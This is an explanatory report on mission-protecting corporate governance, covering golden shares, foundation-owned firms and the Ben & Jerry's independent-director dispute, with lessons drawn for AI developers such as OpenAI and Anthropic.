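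Within three months of receiving the share, the government threatened to use it. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would invoke the golden share, and the company announced that it would go on supplying slabs "indefinitely". WTTW News' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) gives the White House's account, which U.S. Steel declined to discuss. The plan may not have counted as idling the plant under the charter, since the company was not laying anyone off, but the threat worked without a court having to decide the question.

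The golden share did not bring back steelmaking at Granite City, where U.S. Steel had shut down the two blast furnaces in 2019 and 2023, before the share existed. It gave the government no power to order the company to relight them. The share also does not stop U.S. Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants inside the United States, the United Steelworkers' main fear about the takeover, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The union gained job protections that it would normally have had to bargain for. But Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, called the share "a wild card" under a president with no settled commitment to unions, and other labour experts expected the investment rules to make the company more cautious about raising wages.

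### Does any state hold one in an AI developer?

No big American developer has disclosed a government golden share. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, none of them created for a government. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have agreements with OpenAI but own no shares in it.

American politicians and executives have mostly discussed ordinary ownership. Since the U.S. Steel deal, the Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American public funds. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not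 Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026).

A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits and, if the stock carried votes, 5% of the votes. It would include a veto only if the charter granted one. Half of the votes would let the government block any decision that needs a majority, even if the charter didn't list decisions it could veto.

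China has something close to golden shares. Since about 2020, funds linked to its internet regulator have bought stakes of around 1% in subsidiaries of technology companies, usually with a board seat and reportedly a say over content. Chinese officials call these stakes special management shares. In 2021, one such fund took 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that runs its Chinese apps, along with one of three board seats. TikTok, ByteDance's international video app, has suggested that the stake affects only the subsidiary behind Douyin, its Chinese version.

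ByteDance also develops the Doubao AI models, so a Chinese state fund has special rights inside a company that builds advanced AI. It is unclear whether those rights cover the models, because the fund's stake is in one subsidiary and its full terms are not public. The state AI fund that invested in DeepSeek got better terms than the other investors, but no published document gives it a veto. The Chinese government has many other ways to direct a company, so it may not need a veto.

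### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters adopted its Trust Principles in 1941 to protect its independence and freedom from bias. When it listed on the stock market in 1984, it created a Founders Share to defend those principles. The holder is a company with no shareholders of its own, whose directors are called trustees. It exists partly to ensure that the principles are followed, according to a deed published by Thomson Reuters, as the group is now called. The trustees could outvote all other shareholders to stop a takeover, and could order anyone with more than 15% of the stock to sell some of it.

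The trustees reportedly did so early on, when Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner and a Reuters director, built up a stake above the limit around the time of the listing. They told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a later chairman of the trustees, told this story in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website for Reuters staff past and present. He had heard it from his predecessor.

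The trustees made the opposite choice in 2007, when they backed an £8.7 billion merger between Reuters and the Canadian company Thomson. Thomson's controlling family would own 53% of the new group, although one of the principles barred control by "any one interest, group or faction". Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported that journalists' unions called the safeguards worthless.

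Ellemann-Jensen defended the trustees' consent by arguing that another principle required Reuters to have the resources to stay a leading news business, and that it no longer had them. It had already sold its art and its Fleet Street headquarters. The trustees could have refused, he said, and watched Reuters "continue down the drain". In exchange for their consent, they got a new Founders Share with much the same powers and an extension of the principles to the whole merged company. They could act again if the family's stake fell below 35%, or if any other investor tried to pass 15% without their approval.

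The new documents showed how a share with no economic value can defeat a majority. Under terms from 2008 that Thomson Reuters published, once the holder of the Founders Share had voted on certain resolutions, the votes of a buyer who had breached the limit counted for a hundredth as much as normal, so 40 million votes would have been reduced to 400,000.

Thomson Reuters at first had two parent companies and a Founders Share in each. When it simplified its structure in 2009, it planned to redeem and cancel one of the shares. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) records a former editor-in-chief's alarm and the company's assurance that the trustees would carry on. They have done so, but if a company can redeem a golden share, a later reorganisation could still remove it.

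### The Purpose Foundation and Ecosia

Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, spends its profits on planting trees and other climate work. In 2018 its owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it. To make this hard to reverse, they gave a small stake with a veto to the Purpose Foundation, a charity that holds similar stakes in other firms, such as the Finnish software company Sharetribe. The foundation usually holds about 1% of the votes in each company. The people who work there hold the rest and run the company as they see fit.

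This is about as narrow as a golden share can be. The foundation only has to notice and veto any attempt to sell the company, pay out its profits or change the rules against doing either, without judging whether Ecosia's plans are wise. There is no well-known case of the foundation using its veto, perhaps because it deters people or because nobody has tried.

### A veto list for an AI company

An AI company can abandon its mission in more ways than a search engine can, so its list would have to be longer. The table gives one possible list and the gap that a simpler clause would leave.

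| Without written consent, the company may not | Gap in a simpler clause |
|---|---|
| Move the weights or training code of a model above a set capability to computers it does not control | A ban on a "sale" misses a licence |
| Change its mission, or the powers of whoever interprets it | A ban on rewording misses a friendlier interpreter |
| Issue voting shares, add votes to existing ones, or promise an investor a veto by contract | A ban on new shares misses side agreements |
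| Merge, sell itself, or make linked deals that take most of its researchers and technology to one buyer | A ban on mergers misses licence-and-hire deals |
| Release a model above the set capability before finishing the tests in its safety policy | A duty to test has no deadline |
| Weaken that safety policy | A veto over releases misses easier tests |
| Amend, redeem or merge away the golden share | A ban on amendment misses the other two |

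If Tern's list mentioned only a "sale of model weights", a non-exclusive licence that came with a copy of the weights would not need the charity's approval, and it might also avoid the fund's veto over a sale. The first row of the table closes this gap but creates a practical problem, because AI companies routinely run their models on other companies' cloud computers. The charity would have to approve some providers in advance and decide how much control over a rented machine is enough. The fourth row can stop Tern from signing a deal that helps the buyer hire its researchers, but it cannot stop them from resigning one by one.

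Even a perfect list would be ineffective if the holder were passive. Requiring written consent is safer than treating silence as agreement, because a deal can't proceed until the holder responds. But the requirement doesn't help if the holder is a charity that signs whatever Tern sends. The Reuters trustees met twice a year, and Ellemann-Jensen said they could not look into every corner of a company with 60,000 employees. Trustees like these could handle a takeover bid, which would make the news, but they would be much less likely to spot a licence whose technical appendix included a copy of the weights. The holder of an AI company's golden share would need paid technical staff, a right to see contracts before Tern signs them, and money that Tern could not cut off.

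There is also a case for a holder that rarely uses its powers. In a letter to The Baron (2013), Ure, a former adviser to the Reuters board, compared the Founders Share powers to nuclear weapons, which are best left unused. He thought a well-run, growing business protected Reuters' values better than any veto. But unused powers deter a company only if it believes the holder might use them, and after 2007 the Reuters unions had reason to doubt that the holder would.

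### What a veto cannot make happen

With this list, the charity could stop Tern from transferring its weights or changing its mission. It could also delay a release until the tests were done, because the fifth row makes testing a condition of something Tern wants to do. It could not make Tern design better tests, hire good people to run them or share the results with other laboratories. U.S. Steel's charter shows that a lawyer can word an order as a veto, but only for duties that someone thought of in advance, and a holder with enough of these vetoes would be running the company.

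A veto also doesn't raise money. If Tern could not pay for its next data centre and the only willing investor insisted on new voting shares, the charity could refuse in order to protect the mission, but Tern would fall behind. Reuters' trustees faced that choice in 2007 and gave up the rule against a controlling owner. An AI company's need for computing power can grow much faster than a news agency's need for cash, so its golden shareholder might face the same choice every year or two.

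## Companies owned by foundations and trusts

A golden share lets its holder block a few decisions in a company that other people own. Some founders and their heirs have gone further and put a foundation or a trust in control of the whole company. Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Hershey have been controlled this way for decades, and no outsider has taken them over. But the people who run the foundation or trust usually choose their own successors, and in most cases nobody else can overrule them.

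Foundation ownership is most common in northern Europe. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The paper's term for such an owner is an industrial foundation, a nonprofit with a controlling stake in an otherwise ordinary company. Typically the company's founder sets it up late in life instead of leaving the company to heirs. American examples are rare, partly because a 1969 tax law bars private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

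### Four ways to divide votes and money

| Company | Votes | Equity | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation, 77% | Foundation, about 28% | Yes |
| Hershey | School trust, about 80% | School trust, a little over a quarter | Yes |
| Bosch | Separate voting body, 93% | Charity, about 94% | None beyond the founding family |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust, 100% | Environmental nonprofit, 98% | None |

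Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, uses supervoting shares. These shares are unlisted, carry ten times the votes of those the public can buy, and belong to a holding company wholly owned by the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025) gives the resulting split between votes and capital. Hershey, the American chocolate company, is controlled in much the same way by a trust that pays for a school for children from poor families. The trust's votes let it decide who sits on the board.

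The charity Robert Bosch Stiftung receives nearly all the dividends from Bosch, the German engineering group, but has no votes. The votes belong to Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, whose members hold almost no equity and choose their own successors. This is close to the arrangement supported by Hart's prison example, because the people with the residual right have no claim on the profits. The charity cannot press for higher dividends, and the voting body gains nothing from paying them. However, former chief executives of Bosch have led the voting body, so it is not very independent of the managers it oversees.

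In 2022, Yvon Chouinard and his family divided ownership of the clothing company Patagonia in a similar way. They gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust, and the other 98% to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting nature. The family and its advisers guide the trust, so it has not yet operated without them.

Carl Zeiss, the German optics company, belongs entirely to a foundation whose statute forbids it to sell the shares. The company raised outside money by listing a medical subsidiary, so the parent still has no outside stockholders. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes the Firefox browser, so no investor can buy votes in it. But that company gets most of its revenue from Google, which makes a rival browser and pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Google could put Mozilla in serious trouble by ending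 those payments.

### Survival, managers and profits

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. All the firms were outside finance and had assets of at least 1 million kroner (about €130,000).

| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
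| Firms alive at age 30 that were gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Firms that closed or merged into another | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |

The first row overstates the survival advantage of foundation-owned companies. A founder might donate a company some 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed earlier never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The second row removes most of this bias by starting at age 30, and the gap is still very large. Some bias remains, because a company that a foundation received at age 45 must have survived until then.

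Managers also stayed longer at foundation-owned firms. After adjusting for size, results and the number of managers, Thomsen and colleagues found that these firms lost about 0.07 fewer top managers a year than other firms. The average firm had only 1.2 top managers. The difference disappeared after a year of losses, because foundations reacted more strongly to bad results than other owners did.

Foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely to close than family firms, and the difference in managers' departures was less than half as large as in the broader comparison. Much of the stability may therefore come from having a committed owner, whether a family or a foundation.

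The earlier Danish studies that Hansmann and Thomsen review found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others and had steadier earnings. This surprised economists, who expect managers to grow lazy when nobody can dismiss the people above them. But the comparison has weaknesses. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms that are for sale, which removes those firms from the stock-market data. Foundations also have limited capital and may fund only their best projects, which raises the average return without raising total profit. And later research found that smaller foundation-owned firms did worse than their peers, while larger ones did better.

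Founders who choose this form also differ from those who don't, presumably in being prouder of their companies and more interested in seeing them last. Thomsen and colleagues accept that a long-term outlook may lead to foundation ownership as well as result from it. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that foundations had owned most companies in their sample for more than 50 years, by which time the advantage of a strong start should have disappeared. That is a fair answer on profits but a weaker one on survival, because a founder is unlikely to create a perpetual owner for a company they expect to do badly.

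In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the research project, so its sponsors had an interest in the findings. Most studies of these companies look at accounting results, as Block (2020) notes, so they provide little evidence about whether the owners kept to a mission.

### How far the owner should stand from the company

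To find out why some foundations do better than others, Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored each from 0 to 5 on the distance between the foundation and the company. The score rose by a point, for example, if no more than two of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board, if the foundation had its own office, or if it owned more than one company. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher. The average return in the sample was 5%.

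Companies that shared two or fewer directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more. Companies did best when they shared some directors with the foundation, but these made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board. Those with no shared directors did worse, perhaps because nobody told the foundation what was happening inside the company. Even so, 39% of the companies had boards that overlapped completely.

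By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic both fall outside the best range. OpenAI is above it, with nine of its foundation's 11 directors (82%) also on the company's board, while Anthropic is below it because none of its trustees sit on its board. The study measured profits, not safety, but a board that cannot judge its managers objectively is likely to have trouble with both.

Profitable companies might find it easier to afford a separate foundation office and outside directors. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen scored 84 of the companies on how they were organised in 1998. Those scores predicted profits in the later period, while profits in 1998 predicted neither later profits nor more distance. The effect was no longer significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but the boards changed too little in those years for this comparison to be very informative.

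Denmark's savings banks are a warning against foundation ownership without enough separation between the foundation and the company. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become listed banks under foundations, and it required a majority of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 that converted, six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, which critics partly blamed on the foundations' weak supervision, and parliament dropped the board-overlap requirement in 2011. The overlap may not have been the main cause, however, because the banks, unlike Denmark's industrial companies, also had no celebrated founder whose work the directors might feel bound to protect.

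### Hershey's attempted sale in 2002

In 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust had more than half of their fund in the Hershey chocolate company. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises charities, had reportedly encouraged them to spread the risk. In July news broke that they planned to sell the whole company. Workers protested, along with residents of Hershey, the town Milton Hershey had built around his factory.

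The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to the county court that oversees charitable trusts and argued that a sale would harm the community. On September 4, about six weeks after the plan became public, a judge barred the trustees from selling without the court's approval. Two weeks later the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. Most of them left the board within months. Pennsylvania passed a law requiring trustees in their position to notify the attorney general before selling control of a company.

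A state official had checked the controller, but more on behalf of the town than the school. Fried and Reiter describe the trustees' sole duty as keeping money flowing to the trust and its beneficiaries, and a sale at a high price could have served that duty well. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimates that stopping the sale cost all stockholders about $2.7 billion, of which roughly $850 million fell on the trust. Hershey's shares had jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after the trustees dropped it.

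Klick and Sitkoff took the jump as a sign that the trust had been a poor owner. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this conclusion rests on one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares beat its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around it. A buyer may also pay a premium because it expects to save money by combining two businesses, even if the existing owner has done nothing wrong.

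The Hershey case is relevant to OpenAI because it shows that an attorney general can stop a charity from selling a company even when the trustees want to sell. But it also shows that the official may be protecting jobs or winning votes instead of defending the charity's purpose. It helped Fisher that everyone in town was talking about the plan. At OpenAI, California's attorney general could get as little as 21 days' notice, about half the time that passed at Hershey between the news and the injunction.

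### Novo Nordisk's new board in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation clearly had power over Novo Nordisk in 2025, but it had usually stayed out of the company's affairs. That changed when the American company Eli Lilly took much of the market for obesity drugs. By November, Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen 51% since the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

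The foundation first asked for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, joined the board as an observer. A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over and announced 9,000 job cuts, but the foundation still thought the directors were moving too slowly.

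On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on changes to the board. The board had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors said they would not stand again. Lund cited the foundation's majority of the votes as one reason for calling a meeting to elect a new board.

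Stockholders elected Sørensen as chair on November 14, along with three other new directors. Only Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not count as independent, and four directors elected by employees stayed on the board. The new directors won over 90% of the votes cast, but the foundation holds 77% of all votes, so the result is little evidence of what other investors thought. If those investors cast only half of their votes, the total could reach 90% with fewer than a quarter of those votes in favor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest stockholder, abstained.

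Some investors welcomed the change. Markus Manns, a fund manager at Union Investment, told Reuters that the company had made "strategic missteps", such as launching Wegovy without enough factories to meet demand. He thought stockholders might tolerate the governance problem for a while. The head of the Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Sørensen said he would stay for two or three years at most, and stockholders re-elected him at the 2026 annual meeting.

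Nobody outside the foundation could have stopped it. The other stockholders had too few votes, and the directors they might have supported had already agreed to leave. The Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) can act if a foundation breaks the law or its own charter. For example, it investigated whether another foundation had made improper grants, loans and payments (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2017). When the Danish government invited the Novo Nordisk Foundation to join a project to protect nature, the foundation's lawyers asked the authority to confirm that it could take part or else to consent (Plesner, *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition*, 2024). But the authority cannot intervene in business decisions, and it had no comparable say over who ran Novo Nordisk, a drug company with more than 78,000 employees.

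That left the foundation's own board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* says the board has ten members, three elected by employees and seven by the existing board. The members elect their chair every year by simple majority, and the chair leaves the room when they discuss his position. The foundation's principles call for the company to have an independent chair, but the foundation's board made what it calls a "temporary exception" for Sørensen. He gave up the chair of the holding company, so he did not lead all three levels at once.

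The foundation had always had the right to choose the directors, and its board can still replace Sørensen, so this was not capture in the full sense. But it shows that a rule about independence gives little protection when the board that wrote it can suspend it. Any promise by the OpenAI Foundation's directors to keep a certain distance from the company would have the same weakness, unless the promise were also in the agreements with the two states.

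### How far the comparison reaches

Fried and Reiter argue that the older companies should not reassure anyone who invests in OpenAI. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no outside investors for a foundation to harm. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their controlling owners want much the same thing as those investors. Hershey's trust needs dividends to pay for its school. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four aims are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, and it needs income from the company to do so. It can meet the fourth, to provide a stable basis for the company's work, largely by staying in control.

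The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require the company to give up a profitable model. The law differs too, since Hershey is a conventional Delaware corporation with no rule like OpenAI's, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter cite, distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to influence what they do. Nearly all the evidence from Denmark concerns the first kind.

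There are good reasons not to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to last as Bosch has. The Danish foundations rarely had to choose between their purpose and their income. They also grew mostly on their own profits, and Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own expansion. An AI company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power is in a very different position.

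The two kinds are less distinct than they look, though. Danish foundations generally refuse to sell their companies, which costs the other stockholders any premium a buyer would have paid. At Hershey in 2002, that premium was about a quarter of the share price. Investors bought shares in the Danish companies anyway, and their demand made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company for a time. So investors will pay for stock in a company they can never control if they expect it to make money. It is less clear what they would do if a guardian repeatedly held back products.

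The findings about supervision also apply when a company's mission conflicts with profit. Overlapping boards are a problem whether guardians are supervising drug sales or the safety of a model. The problem is probably worse at an AI company, because its guardians have less information. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could see from the share price that something was wrong. No market puts a daily price on the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, so guardians who neglect that risk may not find out until it causes harm.

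The age of the arrangements also matters. The founders of most Danish industrial foundations died long ago, and Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that the foundations' directors work hard because they see themselves as the founder's heirs. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei still run OpenAI and Anthropic, and can tell the guardians who are supposed to check those businesses what the founders meant.

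## Ben & Jerry's and the case against independent mission directors

Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker, is a rare older company whose independent directors and profit-seeking owner wanted clearly different things. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to independent directors whom it could not dismiss. The two sides avoided a public fight for two decades, until the directors tried to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Fried and Reiter see the result as a warning for OpenAI, because the directors hurt investors and defeated their own purpose. But by January 2026 a new owner had removed every independent director from the board, so the case is also a warning about giving such directors too little power.

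### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through a dual-class share structure after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Neither founder favored a sale, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000), but shareholders pressed them to accept Unilever's offer of $43.60 a share, almost 25% above the market price. Unilever (2000) valued the deal at $326 million.

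To make its bid stand out, Unilever accepted an 11-seat board for Ben & Jerry's, with nine independent directors and two Unilever appointees, one of them the chief executive. The agreement divided decisions between the two sides.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choosing and removing independent directors | A majority of the independent directors |
| Social mission and the integrity of the brand | The board has "primary responsibility" |
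| New products, product standards, marketing and trademark licences | The chief executive, but the board can veto what would harm the brand |
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance, operations and everything not listed | Unilever |

In Hart's terms, Unilever had the residual right, meaning it decided whatever the documents left open, and the guardians had only specific rights. In OpenAI's 2019 partnership, the charity's directors had the residual right instead. Ben & Jerry's documents also set limits on the mission, listing 11 priorities that included sustainability and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. The mission's objectives could evolve only in keeping with its history, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan".

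The arrangement had no end date. Unilever's chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, said it wasn't "like Unilever can run out the clock", according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, filed jointly with the independent directors.

For two decades the directors used their powers quietly. They say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that they resisted cheaper ingredients. Fried and Reiter add that tensions were frequent and that the directors sometimes considered suing.

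### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and also sold it in West Bank settlements. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. A year later the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors say in their brief that Unilever supported the decision at first, while Fried and Reiter say that the board acted over Unilever's objections.

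The board did not control the announcement. The chief executive, Unilever's appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors told NBC that this was not their position. Fried and Reiter note that Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales because of location, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts those sales at almost $1 billion and the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Zinger sued, as did a group of investors who said Unilever had misled them, but a court dismissed the investors' case.

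Fried and Reiter put the first drop in Unilever's value lower, at almost $10 billion, which is still about 30 times what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and rising commodity prices were cutting its margins, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the Ben & Jerry's dispute. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged him to end the boycott, but Jope had also failed to buy part of the drug company GSK.

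In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the West Bank outright, including rights to the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks but not the English ones. Ben & Jerry's could previously have refused to renew his licence, but now he can sell the ice cream indefinitely. The deal had already closed when the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022).

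The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

The dispute resumed within two years. Unilever refused to fund the groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked their statements on Gaza. They pointed out that Unilever had taken a public position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Fortune (2024). They later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever. Unilever denied censorship and said Stever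 had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever could also put financial pressure on the directors. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and accused the trustees of resisting an audit. The original agreement had guaranteed charitable contributions for only ten years.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that this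 left two of the board's eight members, both linked to the owners.

The agreement let the owner remove an independent director only if most of the others asked it to. Magnum got around this rule by changing who was eligible to serve. It also reportedly blocked a new director the independent directors had chosen. Magnum called its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" in a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

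On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He found that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He ruled that the agreement's list of board powers was exhaustive and did not include that right (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments for themselves, so the court has not yet decided whether the term limit was lawful.

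The ruling is surprising because Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if the social mission was threatened. Any such right apparently did not extend to the independent directors as a group.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely. The directors' backgrounds include environmental justice, civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen objected that the company had added them improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors may care about the mission, but the previous independent directors did not appoint them.

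In March 2026 Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026). In September Magnum accused her of abusive behavior and of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

### The danger of guardians who do too much

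Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to put profit ahead of the mission, because founders, investors and employees with stock all press for growth. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, accept this danger but warn that guardians may also pursue the mission badly, harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended, a result Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". A company can tie directors' pay to profit but has no comparable measure of benefit to society, so guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Investors also cannot dismiss them for failing to do so.

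The case against independent mission directors cites trouble at two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors could not remove the directors who protected the mission. Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever a great deal and left Avi Zinger, the brand's Israeli licensee, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, partly over safety, but he returned within days and most of them left.

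Fried and Reiter therefore defend termination clauses. Guardians who know that a large majority of stockholders can end their powers will probably avoid decisions that most investors would find unreasonable. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the clause when humanity really is at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention. But they admit that the clause makes guardians more likely to do too little.

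Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the conflicts the paper describes, but does not say which side hired him. Readers should know about his role, though it is no reason to dismiss the argument.

### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose missions conflict sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2026, the three had spent a combined total of about 37 years with such guardians and had two crises. If crises occur at random at a steady rate, two in 37 years is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every five years to one every 150. The guardians may also have had successes that went unnoticed, because a factory that stays open attracts less attention than a boycott.

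Investors' losses alone do not show that guardians failed. A guardian who never cost investors money would hardly be needed, and Fried and Reiter accept that a company can deliberately sacrifice investors' interests for its mission. Their case therefore depends on showing that the guardians also defeated the mission.

The evidence for this is fairly strong at Ben & Jerry's, since Zinger's position improved. But the directors failed largely because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. They argued that the agreement forbade the transfer, but the case settled in 2022 before a court decided. If they had held a clear veto, like the OpenAI Foundation's over sales of material assets, they might have got what they wanted. So the same facts support giving guardians more power almost as well as they support giving them less.

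The directors' aims are also uncertain. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the company's historical, nonpartisan mission. They suggest that the directors may have misjudged their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If they exceeded their mandate, a clearer mandate and someone able to enforce it might have solved the problem without giving investors the power to dismiss the directors.

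Investors might remove guardians even when the guardians were right about a danger. Suppose Tern Labs is worth $10 billion and its trustees block a model that would earn $1 billion. The model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to outsiders, an average cost of $5 billion. Stockholders can lose no more than their investment, so the same risk costs them only about $100 million. On average, they would gain roughly $900 million by ending the trust and releasing the model, though fear of criticism might stop them.

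Anthropic has also changed since Fried and Reiter held it up as the better model. Now that it is listed, the founders and employees appear to hold the power to override its trust, so outside investors no longer have the protection that the paper praised. Even before the listing, Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was untested.

Magnum also removed Ben & Jerry's guardians without a termination clause, which casts doubt on the claim that they were fully insulated. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the removal is in dispute, and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years while the damage occurred. That answers the point about investors' losses, but future guardians may still find that a patient owner with good lawyers can remove them even without such a clause.

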